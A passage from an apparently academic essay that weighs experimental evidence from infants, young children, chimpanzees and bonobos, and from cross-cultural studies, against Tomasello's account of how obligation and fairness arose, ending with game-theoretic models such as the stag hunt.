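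Even if babies expect equal division, they may not think anyone is obliged to divide things equally. A toddler who has seen many snacks divided equally may be surprised when one character gets three bananas and another gets one simply because it is unusual. She also gives up nothing herself, since she is only watching others share. Older children can know what is fair without doing it. Engelmann and Tomasello report that children's own sharing matches their judgements about sharing only from about six or seven.

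Surian and Margoni have some evidence that infants do more than expect fairness. Infants tend to choose fair distributors over unfair ones, and how long they look at an unfair division correlates with how readily they share. But preferring someone who shares well is something like partner choice, and doesn't amount to holding anyone to account.

This reply protects Tomasello's account of obligation but weakens his account of where children get the idea of equal shares. If one-year-olds already expect equal division, they haven't learned it by working with other children. Collaboration may instead lead them to act on that expectation, which is close to what Surian and Margoni conclude. In one study in Corbit's thesis, children thought equal division was fair however other people had earned the goods, but were more willing to intervene against an unfair division if those people had earned the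 goods together. Tomasello could say that the expectation evolved among foraging partners and now appears early in life, as he and Gonzalez-Cabrera suggest for other skills. But then he could no longer use the order in which children develop these abilities as evidence that fairness began in collaboration.

Other children may still influence what toddlers expect. Meristo and colleagues scored each toddler from −1, for looking only at the equal outcome, to 1, for looking only at the unequal one. The 12 who went to preschool averaged 0.31, accounting for about half of the overall effect, while the other 42 averaged 0.08, which isn't clearly different from zero. Having siblings made no detectable difference, although an earlier experiment had found that infants with siblings paid more attention to unfair outcomes. How much parents talked about thoughts and feelings made no detectable difference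 either. The preschool group was very small, and parents who choose preschool may differ from other parents in ways that affect their children. If preschool does have an effect, it fits Tomasello's emphasis on peers better than his emphasis on collaboration, since toddlers at preschool can also learn about equal portions by watching adults hand out snacks.

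## Experiments and observations with chimpanzees and bonobos

Comparisons between species may be better evidence of where obligation and fairness began than the order in which children develop. Chimpanzees and bonobos, the closest living relatives of humans, form alliances, and chimpanzees also hunt in groups. If they cooperate in these ways without feeling that they owe their partners anything, cooperation alone isn't enough to produce a sense of obligation.

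Tomasello argued in 2023 that apes use their partners as "social tools". On this view, a chimpanzee that needs help moving a heavy box to get the food inside treats its partner as a means of getting the food. If the partner stops helping, the chimpanzee tries something else or gives up, but has no complaint against the partner. Most of the evidence for this view consists of apes failing to do things in experiments, and those failures could have many explanations.

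### Choosing to work together

Rekers, Haun and Tomasello (2011), in *Children, but not chimpanzees, prefer to collaborate*, let three-year-olds in Germany and chimpanzees in a Congolese sanctuary choose between two ways of getting food: pulling both ends of a rope themselves, or pulling one end while a companion pulled the other. The researchers tried to remove any obvious advantage of either method. According to the Max Planck Society's *Children prefer cooperation* (2011), the children worked together more than 78% of the time and the chimpanzees about 58%, which the researchers regarded as choosing at random. In another experiment, Bullinger and colleagues (2011) found that chimpanzees preferred to work alone.

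This may help to explain why people cooperate so readily, but it isn't evidence about obligation, since a child may simply enjoy having someone at the other end of the rope. It also doesn't show that chimpanzees are unable to act jointly. The philosopher Angelica Kaufmann argues in *Evolutionarily primitive social entities* (2026) that many of the apes' failures may come from a lack of interest rather than inability. If so, it is more useful to ask whether apes want to cooperate as humans do than whether they can.

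Tomasello's 2005 proposal was about a difference in abilities, but his 2023 paper is mostly about motives. He sorts human motives into sympathy ("you > me"), fairness ("you = me") and commitment ("we > me"). Obligation is a motive on his account, so he can accept much of what Kaufmann says about apes' lack of interest and still think that they lack a sense of obligation. He would find it harder to maintain that they have no capacity for shared intentionality.

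### When a partner stops

Warneken, Chen and Tomasello, in *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees* (2006), compared 32 children aged 18 or 24 months with three young human-raised chimpanzees. Each did four tasks with an adult human. Two tasks produced a reward, such as a toy or food inside a tube that opened only when someone pulled at each end. The other two were games without a reward, such as bouncing a block on a small trampoline that two partners had to hold up. In some rounds the adult stopped for 15 seconds and looked at the child or chimpanzee without responding.

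Every child tried at least once to bring the adult back, for example by pointing at the apparatus or pushing the dropped end of the tube towards him. The children communicated with him in about 60% of the interruptions, but the chimpanzees never did. In 22 interruptions, the chimpanzees tried to manage alone 11 times, lost interest in the task 8 times and waited 3 times. They also had no interest in the trampoline. In a game where one player slid an object down a tube and the other caught it in a can, the children always used the can when it was their turn to catch, while the chimpanzees used their hands, if they played at all.

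The contrast is striking, but three chimpanzees are too few to represent their species, and one of them made six of the 11 attempts to manage alone. The researchers couldn't reliably code where the chimpanzees were looking, so they may have missed glances that served as requests. They also acknowledge that the games may have been dull for chimpanzees. MacLean and Hare later tried other games in *Spontaneous triadic engagement in bonobos* (2013). Tomasello reports that chimpanzees and bonobos joined in some of these with humans, but not with their own species.

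In other experiments, the three chimpanzees asked for help by handing people containers they couldn't open themselves. An inability to communicate therefore doesn't explain their silence here, and Warneken and colleagues think they were silent because they had never formed a joint goal with their partner. But other chimpanzees have tried to bring a partner back. Hirata, Morimura and Fuwa (2010) describe a 1937 experiment in which two chimpanzees learned to pull a box together. When one wasn't motivated to pull, the other touched her, put an arm over her or called out. Warneken and colleagues discount such cases because they followed long training and involved physically moving the partner. The training does matter, but the second objection doesn't apply to calling out.

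If an ape tried to bring a partner back, that wouldn't prove it felt let down, since an ape that saw its partner as a tool might do the same to get the tool working again. Warneken and colleagues admit that they can't fully rule out this explanation for the children. Their best evidence against it is that 30 of the 32 children put a toy back into the apparatus after getting it out, apparently to play again. But even if the children wanted to continue together, they may not have felt that their partner owed them this, and the same is true of the older children who urged on a partner.

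### Helping a partner finish

Three-year-olds are more likely to help another child get a reward if the two have been working together. Greenberg, Hamann and colleagues (2010), in *Chimpanzee helping in collaborative and noncollaborative contexts*, gave chimpanzees a similar task. One animal already had its food, and the other needed help to get its own. In one condition the two had begun pulling together, while in the other the first animal had received its food for free. The chimpanzees often helped, even when the other animal didn't ask, and they helped more than in a control condition where it didn't need help. But having begun the job together made no difference to how much they helped.

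Greenberg and colleagues found that chimpanzees often went on to help a partner get food after getting their own reward, and concluded that chimpanzee helping was more robust than researchers had believed. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim for which Tomasello cited it in 2023, that chimpanzees "cease to collaborate as soon as they have obtained their reward". It does support a narrower claim, that chimpanzees don't treat having started something together as an additional reason to help. Tomasello's theory depends on this narrower claim, since sympathy could explain the helping that Greenberg and colleagues observed.

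Tomasello also thinks that chimpanzees and children help for different reasons. In an experiment he describes, someone reached for a tool that the chimpanzee or child watching knew was broken. Chimpanzees fetched the broken tool, while three-year-olds fetched the one that would work. In another experiment, researchers measured arousal, using pupil size in children. Children calmed down equally whether they helped an adult themselves or saw someone else do it, but chimpanzees were more satisfied when they did the helping. Tomasello infers that chimpanzees help partly to win friends, so they want to give the other animal what it asks for and to get the credit.

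If apes help in order to make friends, their helping would differ from disinterested concern, but it wouldn't be purely instrumental, like using a tool, because they would care how the recipient regards them. Tomasello thinks early humans acquired this attitude, among others, through partner choice.

### Food in one pile

Many early experiments made chimpanzees look like poor cooperators because researchers had paired animals that didn't get on. Melis, Hare and Tomasello (2006), in *Engineering cooperation in chimpanzees*, first measured how readily pairs shared food and then gave them two ropes to pull at the same time. Pairs that shared well cooperated without training, but pairs that shared badly usually didn't. Animals that had succeeded stopped cooperating when they got a less tolerant partner, even if the food was spread out. Bullinger and colleagues report that even tolerant pairs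 stopped working together when the food was in one pile.

Three-year-olds, by contrast, mostly shared a common pile. A chimpanzee that refuses to pull for a pile of food may be acting sensibly, because it gains nothing by helping if a stronger animal will take everything. The refusal is compatible with Tomasello's view that chimpanzees have no sense of deserving a share, but it would also occur if the weaker animal thought the arrangement unfair and couldn't do anything about it.

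In two studies, bonobos cooperated more than chimpanzees when one animal could take all the food. Hare, Melis and colleagues attributed this to bonobos' greater tolerance in *Tolerance Allows Bonobos to Outperform Chimpanzees on a Cooperative Task* (2007). Their bonobos weren't better at the basic pulling task, which four of eight bonobo pairs and 11 of 16 chimpanzee pairs solved. Nolte, Sterck and van Leeuwen (2023) used a somewhat different method in *Does tolerance allow bonobos to outperform chimpanzees on a cooperative task?* and again found that bonobos cooperated more over food that one animal could monopolise. But the two species were equally willing to feed side by side, so something other than tolerance may explain the difference.

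Results also differ when apes can choose their own partners. In *Ape duos and trios*, Suchak and colleagues (2014) gave a group of 11 chimpanzees access to a tray that took two or three animals to pull in. Without any training, they succeeded 3,565 times. They preferred to approach the tray when relatives or animals of similar rank were nearby, and they learned to pull less when they had no partner. The Max Planck Society's *Chimpanzee cooperators* (2006) describes an earlier experiment in which chimpanzees recognised when they needed help and chose the more effective of two partners.

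These results don't affect Tomasello's claim about obligation, because an animal can choose its partners well without thinking it owes them anything. They matter more for his evolutionary account. If chimpanzees can already choose partners, that ability can't have set humans apart. The difference would have to be how much humans depended on choosing partners, since chimpanzees can feed themselves alone.

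### Unfair offers and unequal pay

In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide something, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. A person who refuses a low offer gives up a gain rather than accept unfair treatment. Jensen, Call and Tomasello adapted the game for chimpanzees in 2007. One chimpanzee chose between two trays with fixed divisions of food and pulled its choice partway. The other could pull the tray the rest of the way or leave it. The first chimpanzee usually chose the tray that favoured itself, and the second accepted nearly any offer that gave it something.

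In 2013, Proctor and colleagues, including Frans de Waal and Sarah Brosnan, obtained what looked like the opposite result. Their chimpanzees chose between two tokens, one for an equal division of food and one for a division that favoured the chooser. A partner then had to hand the token to a human before either got any food. Choosers picked the equal division more often than when the partner had no say, but no partner refused an offer in this experiment either. The two teams disagree about how chimpanzees make offers but agree that they hardly ever refuse one. The lack of refusals is more important for obligation, since refusing an unfair offer would be a kind of protest.

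This evidence isn't conclusive, though. To refuse an offer, a chimpanzee has to give up food it could reach, and an animal that resents its share might still be too hungry to do that. People also dislike unfair offers that they accept.

Better-known evidence that animals care about fairness comes from an experiment that Brosnan and de Waal published in 2003. Capuchin monkeys exchanged a token for a piece of cucumber. When they saw a neighbour get a grape for the same exchange, they became much more likely to refuse the cucumber. Brosnan and colleagues later reported similar behaviour in chimpanzees. According to Tomasello, however, six laboratories using stricter controls failed to replicate the capuchin result, and three studies from one laboratory failed to replicate the chimpanzee result. A 2024 meta-analysis by Ritov and colleagues pooled data from experiments in which animals of many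 species could accept or refuse food. It found no evidence that they refused because another animal was getting more.

Some chimpanzees refuse poor food in experiments on fairness, and Engelmann and colleagues proposed in 2017 that these chimpanzees are disappointed in the human who hands it out. The researchers found that chimpanzees refused more often when a person distributed the food than when a machine did. They did not refuse more often when another chimpanzee was present, as they should have if they were acting from a sense of fairness.

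If this explanation is right, it counts against the idea that apes treat others only as tools. A chimpanzee that takes poor food from a machine but refuses it from a person is responding to how the person treated it as well as to the food. Engelmann and Tomasello say something similar about children. The chimpanzee may only have expected more from people than from machines, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it thought the person was obliged to do better. Still, disappointment in someone is closer to a complaint than Tomasello's general description of apes allows.

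### Beginning, ending and resuming

The strongest evidence that apes have something like joint commitment comes from grooming and play, which they do without human equipment or food rewards. In a 2020 study, Heesen and colleagues interrupted bonobos in a zoo during social activities such as grooming. The bonobos usually resumed the activity, and did so more often than when they were interrupted during solitary activities. How much they communicated when stopping and resuming depended on their relationship with their partner and their role in the activity.

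Tomasello replied that a bonobo that resumes grooming after leaving for food may just enjoy grooming more than the alternatives. This objection is fair, and the comparison with solitary activities doesn't rule it out, because bonobos may prefer company. There would be better evidence of commitment if a bonobo returned to the partner it had left when it could have groomed with one it liked more.

His reply doesn't deal with how apes begin and end these activities. In 2021 Heesen and colleagues reported that bonobos and chimpanzees in zoos usually exchanged looks or other signals before they groomed or played together, and again before they stopped. Bonobos with closer social bonds kept these exchanges shorter, much as people are less formal with friends. The philosopher Dennis Papadopoulos, in *Zhuangzi and collaboration in animals* (2023), takes such signals as evidence of a shared activity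 and even of a joint commitment to it.

This conflicts with two claims Tomasello made in 2023. The first was that an ape that stops collaborating does not "behave in any special way toward their former partner". He also said that children can commit themselves with just a "knowing look", which chimpanzees could use but don't. His example was an experiment in which chimpanzees set off towards a risky joint task and simply hoped their partner would follow. That may be true of chimpanzees working for food, but it doesn't seem true of chimpanzees starting to play.

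Tomasello considers leave-taking perhaps the strongest evidence of commitment in children, so he can't count it for three-year-olds and ignore it in bonobos. But the experimenters could compare children who had agreed to play together with children who were playing without an agreement, and apes have no obvious equivalent of the second group. An ape might also look at its partner before leaving because walking off suddenly could alarm the partner or lead to a fight, even if neither animal thought the other was entitled to a look. Good manners could explain the children's behaviour but are less likely to explain the apes', since apes presumably don't teach each other to take leave.

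Evidence is missing on whether a bonobo objects when its partner walks off without any signal, and whether the one that left then does anything to make up for it. Tomasello says that apes don't become especially upset when a partner stops. Observers of grooming and play could check this repeatedly, without having to interest apes in an experimental object such as a trampoline.

### Hunting monkeys

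Chimpanzees in the Taï Forest of Ivory Coast hunt monkeys in groups. The primatologist Christophe Boesch described them as taking different roles, such as driving the prey or blocking its escape. Kaufmann calls such a group a "hunting team" and thinks it meets Bratman's conditions for shared intention. One chimpanzee may expect to drive a monkey towards a second, which may plan to be there. Their plans fit together, though neither could put its plan into words. Kaufmann argues that such plans don't require concepts or language. She infers from a 2007 paper by Tomasello and Rakoczy that Tomasello has assumed they do, but accepts that his later work needs to be re-examined.

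Kaufmann's argument shows that animals without language could act jointly, but not that chimpanzees do. A chimpanzee that runs to where a monkey is likely to come down would look much the same whether it was carrying out its part of a plan or trying to catch the monkey itself. Kaufmann acknowledges that the question is very controversial. Hepach (2019) summarises the sceptical view that hunting parties form spontaneously and take whatever opportunities arise, without the chimpanzees choosing their partners.

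The way chimpanzees divide meat gives little support to Gilbert's case. Tomasello says that a chimpanzee with meat gives some to its allies or to those who beg and harass it. Melis, Schneider and Tomasello (2011), in *Chimpanzees, Pan troglodytes, share food in the same way*, found that captive chimpanzees shared no differently after working together than after working alone. This counts against the idea that a chimpanzee thinks its fellow hunters deserve a share. But Gilbert doesn't think joint commitment includes a fair division, so chimpanzees could hunt together in her sense and still divide the meat by force.

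### Whether apes could have passed

Papadopoulos thinks the tests for shared intentionality are flawed. Researchers have relied on four signs: learning a partner's role by swapping places, communicating throughout the activity, insisting that it be finished, and sharing more with partners than with others. He argues that people can act together without any of them. People often work side by side in silence, for example. Duck hunters in Minnesota, another of his examples, cooperate by not sharing birds. They keep away from those near another hunter's hide, so that each can collect his own. He also suggests that a child who demands that a reluctant partner keep playing may be the less skilful collaborator, because she isn't adapting to what the other person wants.

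He is right that these signs aren't necessary for joint action. If a person can act jointly without showing them, an ape's failure to show them doesn't prove that it can't act jointly. Persson and colleagues noted that several of the papers they introduced made a related complaint, that researchers can hardly test the theory's concepts.

But his criticism weakens the claim that only humans have shared intentionality more than the claim that only humans have a sense of obligation. Two people can walk together without either ever complaining. It is much harder to see how they could owe each other anything if neither would ever object to the other leaving or feel any need to answer an objection. A readiness to protest and to respond to protest is close to being part of the definition of obligation, so it is fair for Tomasello to test for it.

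The test would be unfair if he accepted only protests in words like "must" and "should". He says he doesn't expect these from apes, but he hasn't said what a wordless protest against a broken commitment would look like. If human complaints began as grumbles, an ape that grumbles when deserted might be at the start of the same process, and the important question would be how the deserter responds.

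The conditions of the experiments also favour children. Warneken and colleagues tested children with a member of their own species but chimpanzees with a member of another. Most of the apes in such experiments live in a few zoos and sanctuaries, and behaviour can differ between groups. Papadopoulos describes an experiment in which chimpanzees could push a button that gave juice to others but not to themselves, and only some groups did so freely. He also cites researchers who changed their measures of joint attention to suit how the Nso and Aka peoples of Central Africa bring up children, giving more weight to touch and less to objects and speech. On these measures chimpanzees did about as well as humans. The older measures may have been biased, or the new ones may no longer measure joint attention in Tomasello's sense.

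Differences between apes and children remain. In several experiments, chimpanzees gave no extra help or food to an animal they had worked with, while three-year-olds in similar experiments did favor their partners. Captivity and strange equipment don't readily explain why chimpanzees that are willing to help ignore whether the other animal has been their partner, though they could make apes less cooperative in general. These results are better evidence for Tomasello than the chimpanzees' indifference to games, but they come largely from researchers who work with him, using a few kinds of task. The main evidence on the other side comes from grooming and play, where there is nothing to divide.

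## Studies of groups, norms and differences between societies

Three-year-olds favour a partner they have worked with, but adults also feel obligations to people who have never been their partners. A man who pushes in front of a queue of strangers may feel guilty, and the strangers will probably complain. The second step of Tomasello's account has to explain cases like this. He thinks children begin, from about their third birthday, to feel towards their group as they already feel towards a partner. Li and colleagues set out the parallels: joint commitments become social norms, helping partners becomes favouring the in-group (the group a person considers their own), and guilt about one's own actions becomes guilt about fellow members' actions.

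All of this could be true even if children learned about partners and groups separately, much as they learn to walk and to talk. So for Tomasello to be right, children must think they owe things to fellow members, in something like the way they owe things to partners, as well as caring about groups and norms.

### Mistakes in a game

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tested whether two- and three-year-olds object when someone else breaks a rule. An adult taught a child a simple game and played it with them. A puppet then asked to join in and made a mistake. In control conditions, the puppet did the same thing in a context where it wasn't a mistake. *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms* (Göckeritz et al., 2014) reports that three-year-olds in the study, and to some extent two-year-olds, protested in normative language.

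These protests differ from a partner's complaint, because children of this age object even when they aren't taking part and lose nothing from the mistake. Tomasello also points out that the children use impersonal wording, such as how "we" do it or how "it is done", as if speaking for everyone who plays.

Someone who moves a bishop sideways in chess makes a mistake but doesn't wrong his opponent. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* similarly argues that the rules that define a game aren't social norms, so experiments with games provide limited evidence about how children come to understand such norms. In *Young children's protest*, Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) also question how much we can learn from children's protests against a puppet. Another commentary on Tomasello's article notes that even infants correct people who call familiar objects by the wrong name.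 The child may be correcting the puppet in the same way.

The two-year-olds raise another problem for Tomasello's theory. In the experiment on leaving a game, children of that age did not acknowledge that they were abandoning an adult they had agreed to play with. If some two-year-olds already protest on behalf of a group's norms, they seem to understand norms before joint commitments, but his theory says joint commitments come first. He could reply that the two-year-olds who protest are only correcting a mistake, but then he needs a reason to think that the three-year-olds are doing something more.

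Children also follow norms themselves, at least sometimes. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) asked children aged three and a half to think of themselves as part of Duke University and choose items for a pretend tea party. Another person then recommended different items. The children gave up their own choices more often if the person said what "we always use" at Duke than if she said what she felt like using that day. The effect was the same whether the speaker was an adult or a child, so obedience to adults can't be the whole explanation. However, the children followed the norm only 28% of the time. They had also heard only what people at Duke always do, so those who followed the norm may have wanted to do the usual thing without feeling that they had to.

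### Norms that children invent

By about five, children can make their own norms. Göckeritz and colleagues gave small groups of children a new game, and the children agreed on how to play it. When other children came to play with the same materials, the first children told them things like "You have to play it this way." Tomasello concludes that children understand norms as getting their force from agreement, whereas the psychologist Jean Piaget had suggested that children see that force as coming from the authority of adults.

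But the newcomers hadn't agreed to anything. In an experiment that Schmidt and colleagues published in 2016, children protested when someone who had agreed to a norm broke it, but not when someone who hadn't agreed did the same thing. If norms bind only the people who have agreed to them, the inventors had no right to tell the newcomers how to play.

The inventors may have thought that anyone who joins a game takes on its rules, as a guest does when sitting down to cards. This would fit Tomasello's idea that a group's norms apply to "anyone who would be one of us". Or they may have thought they could decide the rules because they were there first. On either explanation, the newcomers are bound by a norm they didn't help make, just as members of a tribe are bound by norms they inherit.

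### Groups in matching T-shirts

To find out whether belonging to a group matters in itself, psychologists create groups that have no history. An adult might give a child a green T-shirt and tell her she is in the green group with the other children wearing green. Four- and five-year-olds then like the other green children more, help them more and share more with them. They keep the group's secrets, and in one experiment they preferred to stay with their group even when it meant losing a game.

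A child may give another green child more sweets simply because she likes her, without feeling that she owes her anything. An experiment by Over and colleagues (2016) comes closer to obligation. Five-year-olds learned that a child had done something mean to someone else. They showed more signs of guilt, and were more willing to make amends, when the offender belonged to their own group rather than to another. Liking the offender doesn't obviously explain why they would feel responsible to the victim. But they may have wanted to protect their group's reputation, which Tomasello reports that children of this age also try to do.

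A bigger difficulty for Tomasello is that these groups haven't done anything together. The children in green T-shirts don't depend on one another for food or stickers. If group loyalty grows out of collaboration, it is odd that a T-shirt is enough to produce it. Tomasello can answer that members of large tribes had to recognise one another by such signs, which would explain why similarity matters so much to children. But a tendency to side with people who look or talk like oneself could also have evolved without collaborative hunting.

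Rhodes, another commentator, thinks that children's understanding of obligation may develop from their theories about how social groups work, including groups they don't belong to. Tomasello thinks that children first understand obligations to partners and then extend this understanding to wider groups. He accepts that both processes may contribute, and says that no one has yet studied how they are related.

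One of Tomasello's main pieces of evidence is an experiment that also supports Rhodes's view. In 2012 Rhodes told three- and four-year-olds about two imaginary groups, the flurps and the zazes, and asked them to predict how members would behave. The children expected flurps not to harm other flurps, but objected less to flurps harming zazes. They did not expect flurps to help one another more than they helped zazes. Tomasello takes this as evidence that the children were thinking about obligation. If they had only assumed that people are nicer to their own kind, they should also have expected more help within the group.

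He is probably right that niceness alone doesn't explain the difference. But children may expect groups to be rivals, and a child who predicts that flurps will hit zazes doesn't necessarily think they are allowed to.

We also wouldn't expect this pattern if obligations to a group were a larger version of obligations to a partner. Partners in the experiments waited for each other, did each other's work and shared what they had earned. The children in Rhodes's experiment thought Flurps only had to avoid harming each other. Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro pointed out in their commentary that adults treat prohibitions as mandatory and doing good as more optional. If children do too, that would explain why they judged harm and help differently. But Tomasello then needs to explain why partners' obligation to help each other didn't extend to the group.

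### Sharing in different societies

Tomasello thinks that obligations between partners come from acting together, so his theory implies that children everywhere should begin to feel these obligations at a similar age. Differences between societies should appear later, as children learn the norms of their own society.

Tomasello says that the evidence fits this prediction. He cites House and colleagues (2013), among others, who found that children in different societies share in similar ways when young and diverge in middle childhood. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (2026) puts the start of this divergence at about seven to ten. Some of the evidence comes from a game in which a child chooses between two ways of dividing something with another child, who has no say. German children aged six to nine were more likely to share in this game if the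 experimenter told them they could share as they thought they ought to than if she told them to share as they wished. So these children knew a norm about sharing that they didn't always follow, and a reminder made them more likely to follow it.

Blake and colleagues (2015) studied inequity aversion in seven societies. Cultures differ most over advantageous inequity aversion, which is reluctance to get more than others. *Is Distributional Justice Equivalent to Prosocial Sharing in Children's Cognition?* (2022) reports that children in some cultures begin to refuse the larger share in middle childhood, while children in others don't. It also reports that when children had an odd number of things to divide, American children preferred to throw the extra one away, while Ugandan children tended to let someone have more. The Ugandan children may care less about equality or more about avoiding waste.

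This matters because refusing the larger share is the best evidence that a child feels a demand to give something up. If such refusals depend on culture, understanding fairness isn't enough to produce them. Tomasello can point out that older children in both rural Canada and rural India refused the larger share after working together. Collaboration may lead children to refuse it even in places where they otherwise wouldn't, though researchers would have to test this in more than two places.

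Schäfer and colleagues (2015) studied how children aged four to eleven, from one Western industrialised society and two small-scale African ones, divided things they had obtained together. The extent to which they gave more to those who had produced more depended on the society. In another comparison, Chinese and German children gave more weight to who had done the work than Kenyan children did.

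Tomasello assigns these differences to his second step because the youngest children Schäfer and colleagues studied were four. The differences still make it harder to draw conclusions about early hunters from Western children. If working together doesn't by itself settle how much the work should count, the hunters could have reached several different views about who deserved what.

Younger children may also be less alike than Tomasello suggests. He says that three-year-olds across cultures give away, on average, about a quarter of the things they are free to share. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes an experiment in which children of three and five from seven cultural groups could share six or seven pieces of food with the experimenter. In four of the groups, the most common response was to keep everything. When the items were more valuable,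 children in all but one group were overwhelmingly selfish.

The children in that experiment hadn't worked for the food, so it doesn't show how they would have treated a partner. Researchers could test this by giving Hamann and colleagues' board and marbles to three-year-olds in a range of societies. If joint work makes them share more equally everywhere, even where children usually keep windfalls, that would strongly support Tomasello. He accepts that his account of development can't count as universally valid while the only children studied closely from infancy onwards come from Western, industrialised societies.

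### Babies in Sweden and Kenya

Tomasello has said that cultural differences in children's moral actions and judgments before the age of three would "call into question" his account of development. He adds that there is very little evidence about children this young, partly because toddlers in many small-scale societies are shy with adults.

Meristo and Zeidler (2022), in *Cross-cultural differences in early expectations about third party resource distribution*, avoided shyness by sitting infants on a parent's lap in front of a screen. They tested 54 infants aged 12 to 20 months: 16 from Gothenburg in Sweden, 21 Samburu and 17 Kikuyu. The Samburu are Kenyan herders whose social standing depends largely on age and sex. The Kikuyu, also from Kenya, traditionally farmed and now have less rigid hierarchies.

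Infants watched a screen on which a circle with a face carried two strawberries to two triangles. Each infant saw only one ending, in which the triangles got one strawberry each or one triangle got both. Swedish infants looked longer at the unequal ending, as infants in other Western experiments have done. Samburu infants looked longer at the equal ending, and Kikuyu infants looked about as long at one ending as at the other. A difference this large between the three groups would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

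Meristo and Zeidler infer that Samburu infants expect unequal divisions. They suggest that people who deal with each other for years can even things out, so an infant may see many divisions that look unequal and never notice that the other person gets more on another day. But only about eight to ten infants in each society saw each ending. The doubt about what a long look means applies here too, since infants who find a task hard sometimes look longer at what they expect. Meristo and Zeidler found no difference in how closely the three groups watched the film as a whole, which counts against the simplest version of this doubt, but they say that the Samburu result needs independent confirmation.

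Tomasello can say that watching strawberries isn't a moral action or judgment. He calls infants' expectations about shapes on a screen non-normative, so on his view a difference in these expectations isn't the kind of evidence he asked for. This reply seems fair. The Samburu result may even help him against Surian and Margoni, who argued that babies expect equal division long before they can collaborate. If Samburu babies don't, this expectation may come from what babies see around them and need not be an early form of a universal sense of fairness, but that wouldn't show that it comes from collaboration.

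His test is also easy to pass. Even in the Western societies where most of the experiments took place, two-year-olds don't reliably share more after working together and don't take leave when they abandon a game. At three, when children do these things, they also enforce norms. So there is hardly any period when children feel obligations to partners but haven't begun to learn their group's norms. Almost any difference between societies will appear late enough for him to attribute it to those norms. A finding that three-year-olds in some societies treat partners no better than they treat other children would be a more serious problem for his theory than anything researchers are likely to find in younger children.

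### Harm to outsiders

In their commentary on Tomasello's article, Killen and Dahl object that people judge their group's norms for themselves. They also point out that people often apply moral judgments to members of other groups. They mention civil rights movements, in which people oppose their own society's norms because those norms are unjust. Tomasello relies on Korsgaard's account of identity, and Killen and Dahl borrow her example that a good soldier obeys orders but a good person refuses to take part in a massacre.

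*Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* (2020) suggests that young children already distinguish morality from what the group or an adult says. It reports that three-year-olds judge breaches of moral norms, such as hurting or stealing, to be more serious than breaches of convention and less dependent on authority. They also protest when a puppet tries to opt out of a moral rule, but not when it tries to opt out of a conventional one. This is hard to explain if all norms are agreements, since people can usually decline to join an agreement.

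Tomasello replied that he agrees "wholeheartedly" that people face conflicting obligations, and that they form a moral identity by deciding between them. His theory allows people to disagree with their group. In one experiment he cites, five-year-olds saw three other children behave callously to a child in need, and many helped the child anyway. A campaigner can also oppose one of his society's norms by appealing to another that the society claims to accept. But this reply deals only with people who belong to the group. It doesn't explain why anyone would feel obliged to outsiders, and Tomasello thinks the sense of obligation stops at the group's border.

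In an experiment by Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012), three-year-olds saw someone break a conventional norm of the children's own group, and they protested more if the offender was a member than if he was an outsider. When someone broke a moral norm by harming another person, they protested equally in both cases. This could mean that the children applied the moral norm regardless of group, which would support Killen and Dahl. But according to Tomasello, the victim was a member of the children's own group, so they may only have been protecting one of their own. He suggests that they saw the harm as a threat to the group's well-being.

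So the experiment shows that children expect outsiders to obey moral norms, but it doesn't show that they think these norms protect outsiders. Even the first finding is a little surprising on Tomasello's theory, because people who protest to an outsider treat him as someone who can understand the demand and answer it. If children thought outsiders were not part of the "we" that makes demands legitimate, they might fear a violent outsider or try to stop him, but it would make little sense to tell him what one mustn't do.

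Harm to an outsider is the decisive case for whether obligations stop at the edge of the group. Tomasello thinks they do, and cites Rhodes and Chalik (2013) in support. Killen and Dahl cite the same work as finding that children judge such harm to be wrong, even if they think some kinds of harm to a fellow member are more serious. If children do judge it wrong, Killen and Dahl have the stronger argument, because a weaker obligation is still an obligation. They also report that children from various backgrounds think moral obligations apply to people of other ethnic groups. However, the kind of harm may matter. *Group norms and moral development* (2022) describes an experiment in which group membership didn't affect how children judged physical aggression, particularly when it was intentional, but did affect how they judged other kinds of harm, such as damage to someone's relationships.

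Tomasello could answer that children object to hurting outsiders out of sympathy, which he agrees can extend to anyone. He has suggested a way to tell sympathy from obligation, by asking whether we would owe Martians an apology if we failed to cooperate with them. An experimenter could ask whether a green child who pushes a yellow child has to apologize to him, and whether the yellow child would be right to complain if she didn't. Sympathy might make a child want to comfort him, but it wouldn't give him a right to an apology.

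T-shirt color may be too weak a group boundary for this experiment. A child in a yellow shirt who speaks the same language and goes to the same preschool as a child in a green shirt is still one of "us" in most ways that matter, so Tomasello could say that this is why the child in green owes him an apology. Children from different ethnic groups would provide a better test, but the researchers would have to establish in advance whom each child regards as part of the group. Otherwise, Tomasello could widen the "we" afterwards to include everyone to whom a child turned out to feel obliged, and no result could show that obligation extends beyond the group.

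## Game theory models of fairness, and tests of bargaining in adult judgment

The members of any "we" still have to settle who does what and who gets how much. Game theorists study these problems by writing down what each person would gain from every combination of choices. Most of their models start with separate individuals who pursue their own goals. If such individuals would cooperate and share fairly anyway, a "we" may explain less than Tomasello thinks.

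### Hunting a stag

Li and colleagues compare early humans' foraging to the stag hunt, a game based on a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters set out separately, and each must choose between a stag and a hare. If both go for the stag, they get 4 units of food each. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. One hunter can catch a hare, which is worth 3 units. Li and colleagues think that other apes have stuck to the equivalent of hares, the fruit and leaves they gather alone.

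If Adam thinks Eve will join him with probability p, hunting the stag is worth 4p to him on average. This beats the 3 he would get from a hare only if p is above 3/4. Eve's calculation is the same. If each is 70% sure of the other, both will chase hares, though both would have eaten better if they had trusted each other. Hunting the stag together and chasing hares separately are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither hunter can do better by switching alone.

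Talking should help in this version of the game. Adam gets 3 from a hare whatever Eve does, so he has no reason to lie when he says he will hunt the stag. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) gives a version in which talking is less useful. A hare is worth 3 to Adam if Eve hunts the stag, but only 2 if they both hunt hares. Adam now gains by persuading her to hunt the stag whatever he plans to do, so she learns nothing about his plans from what he says.

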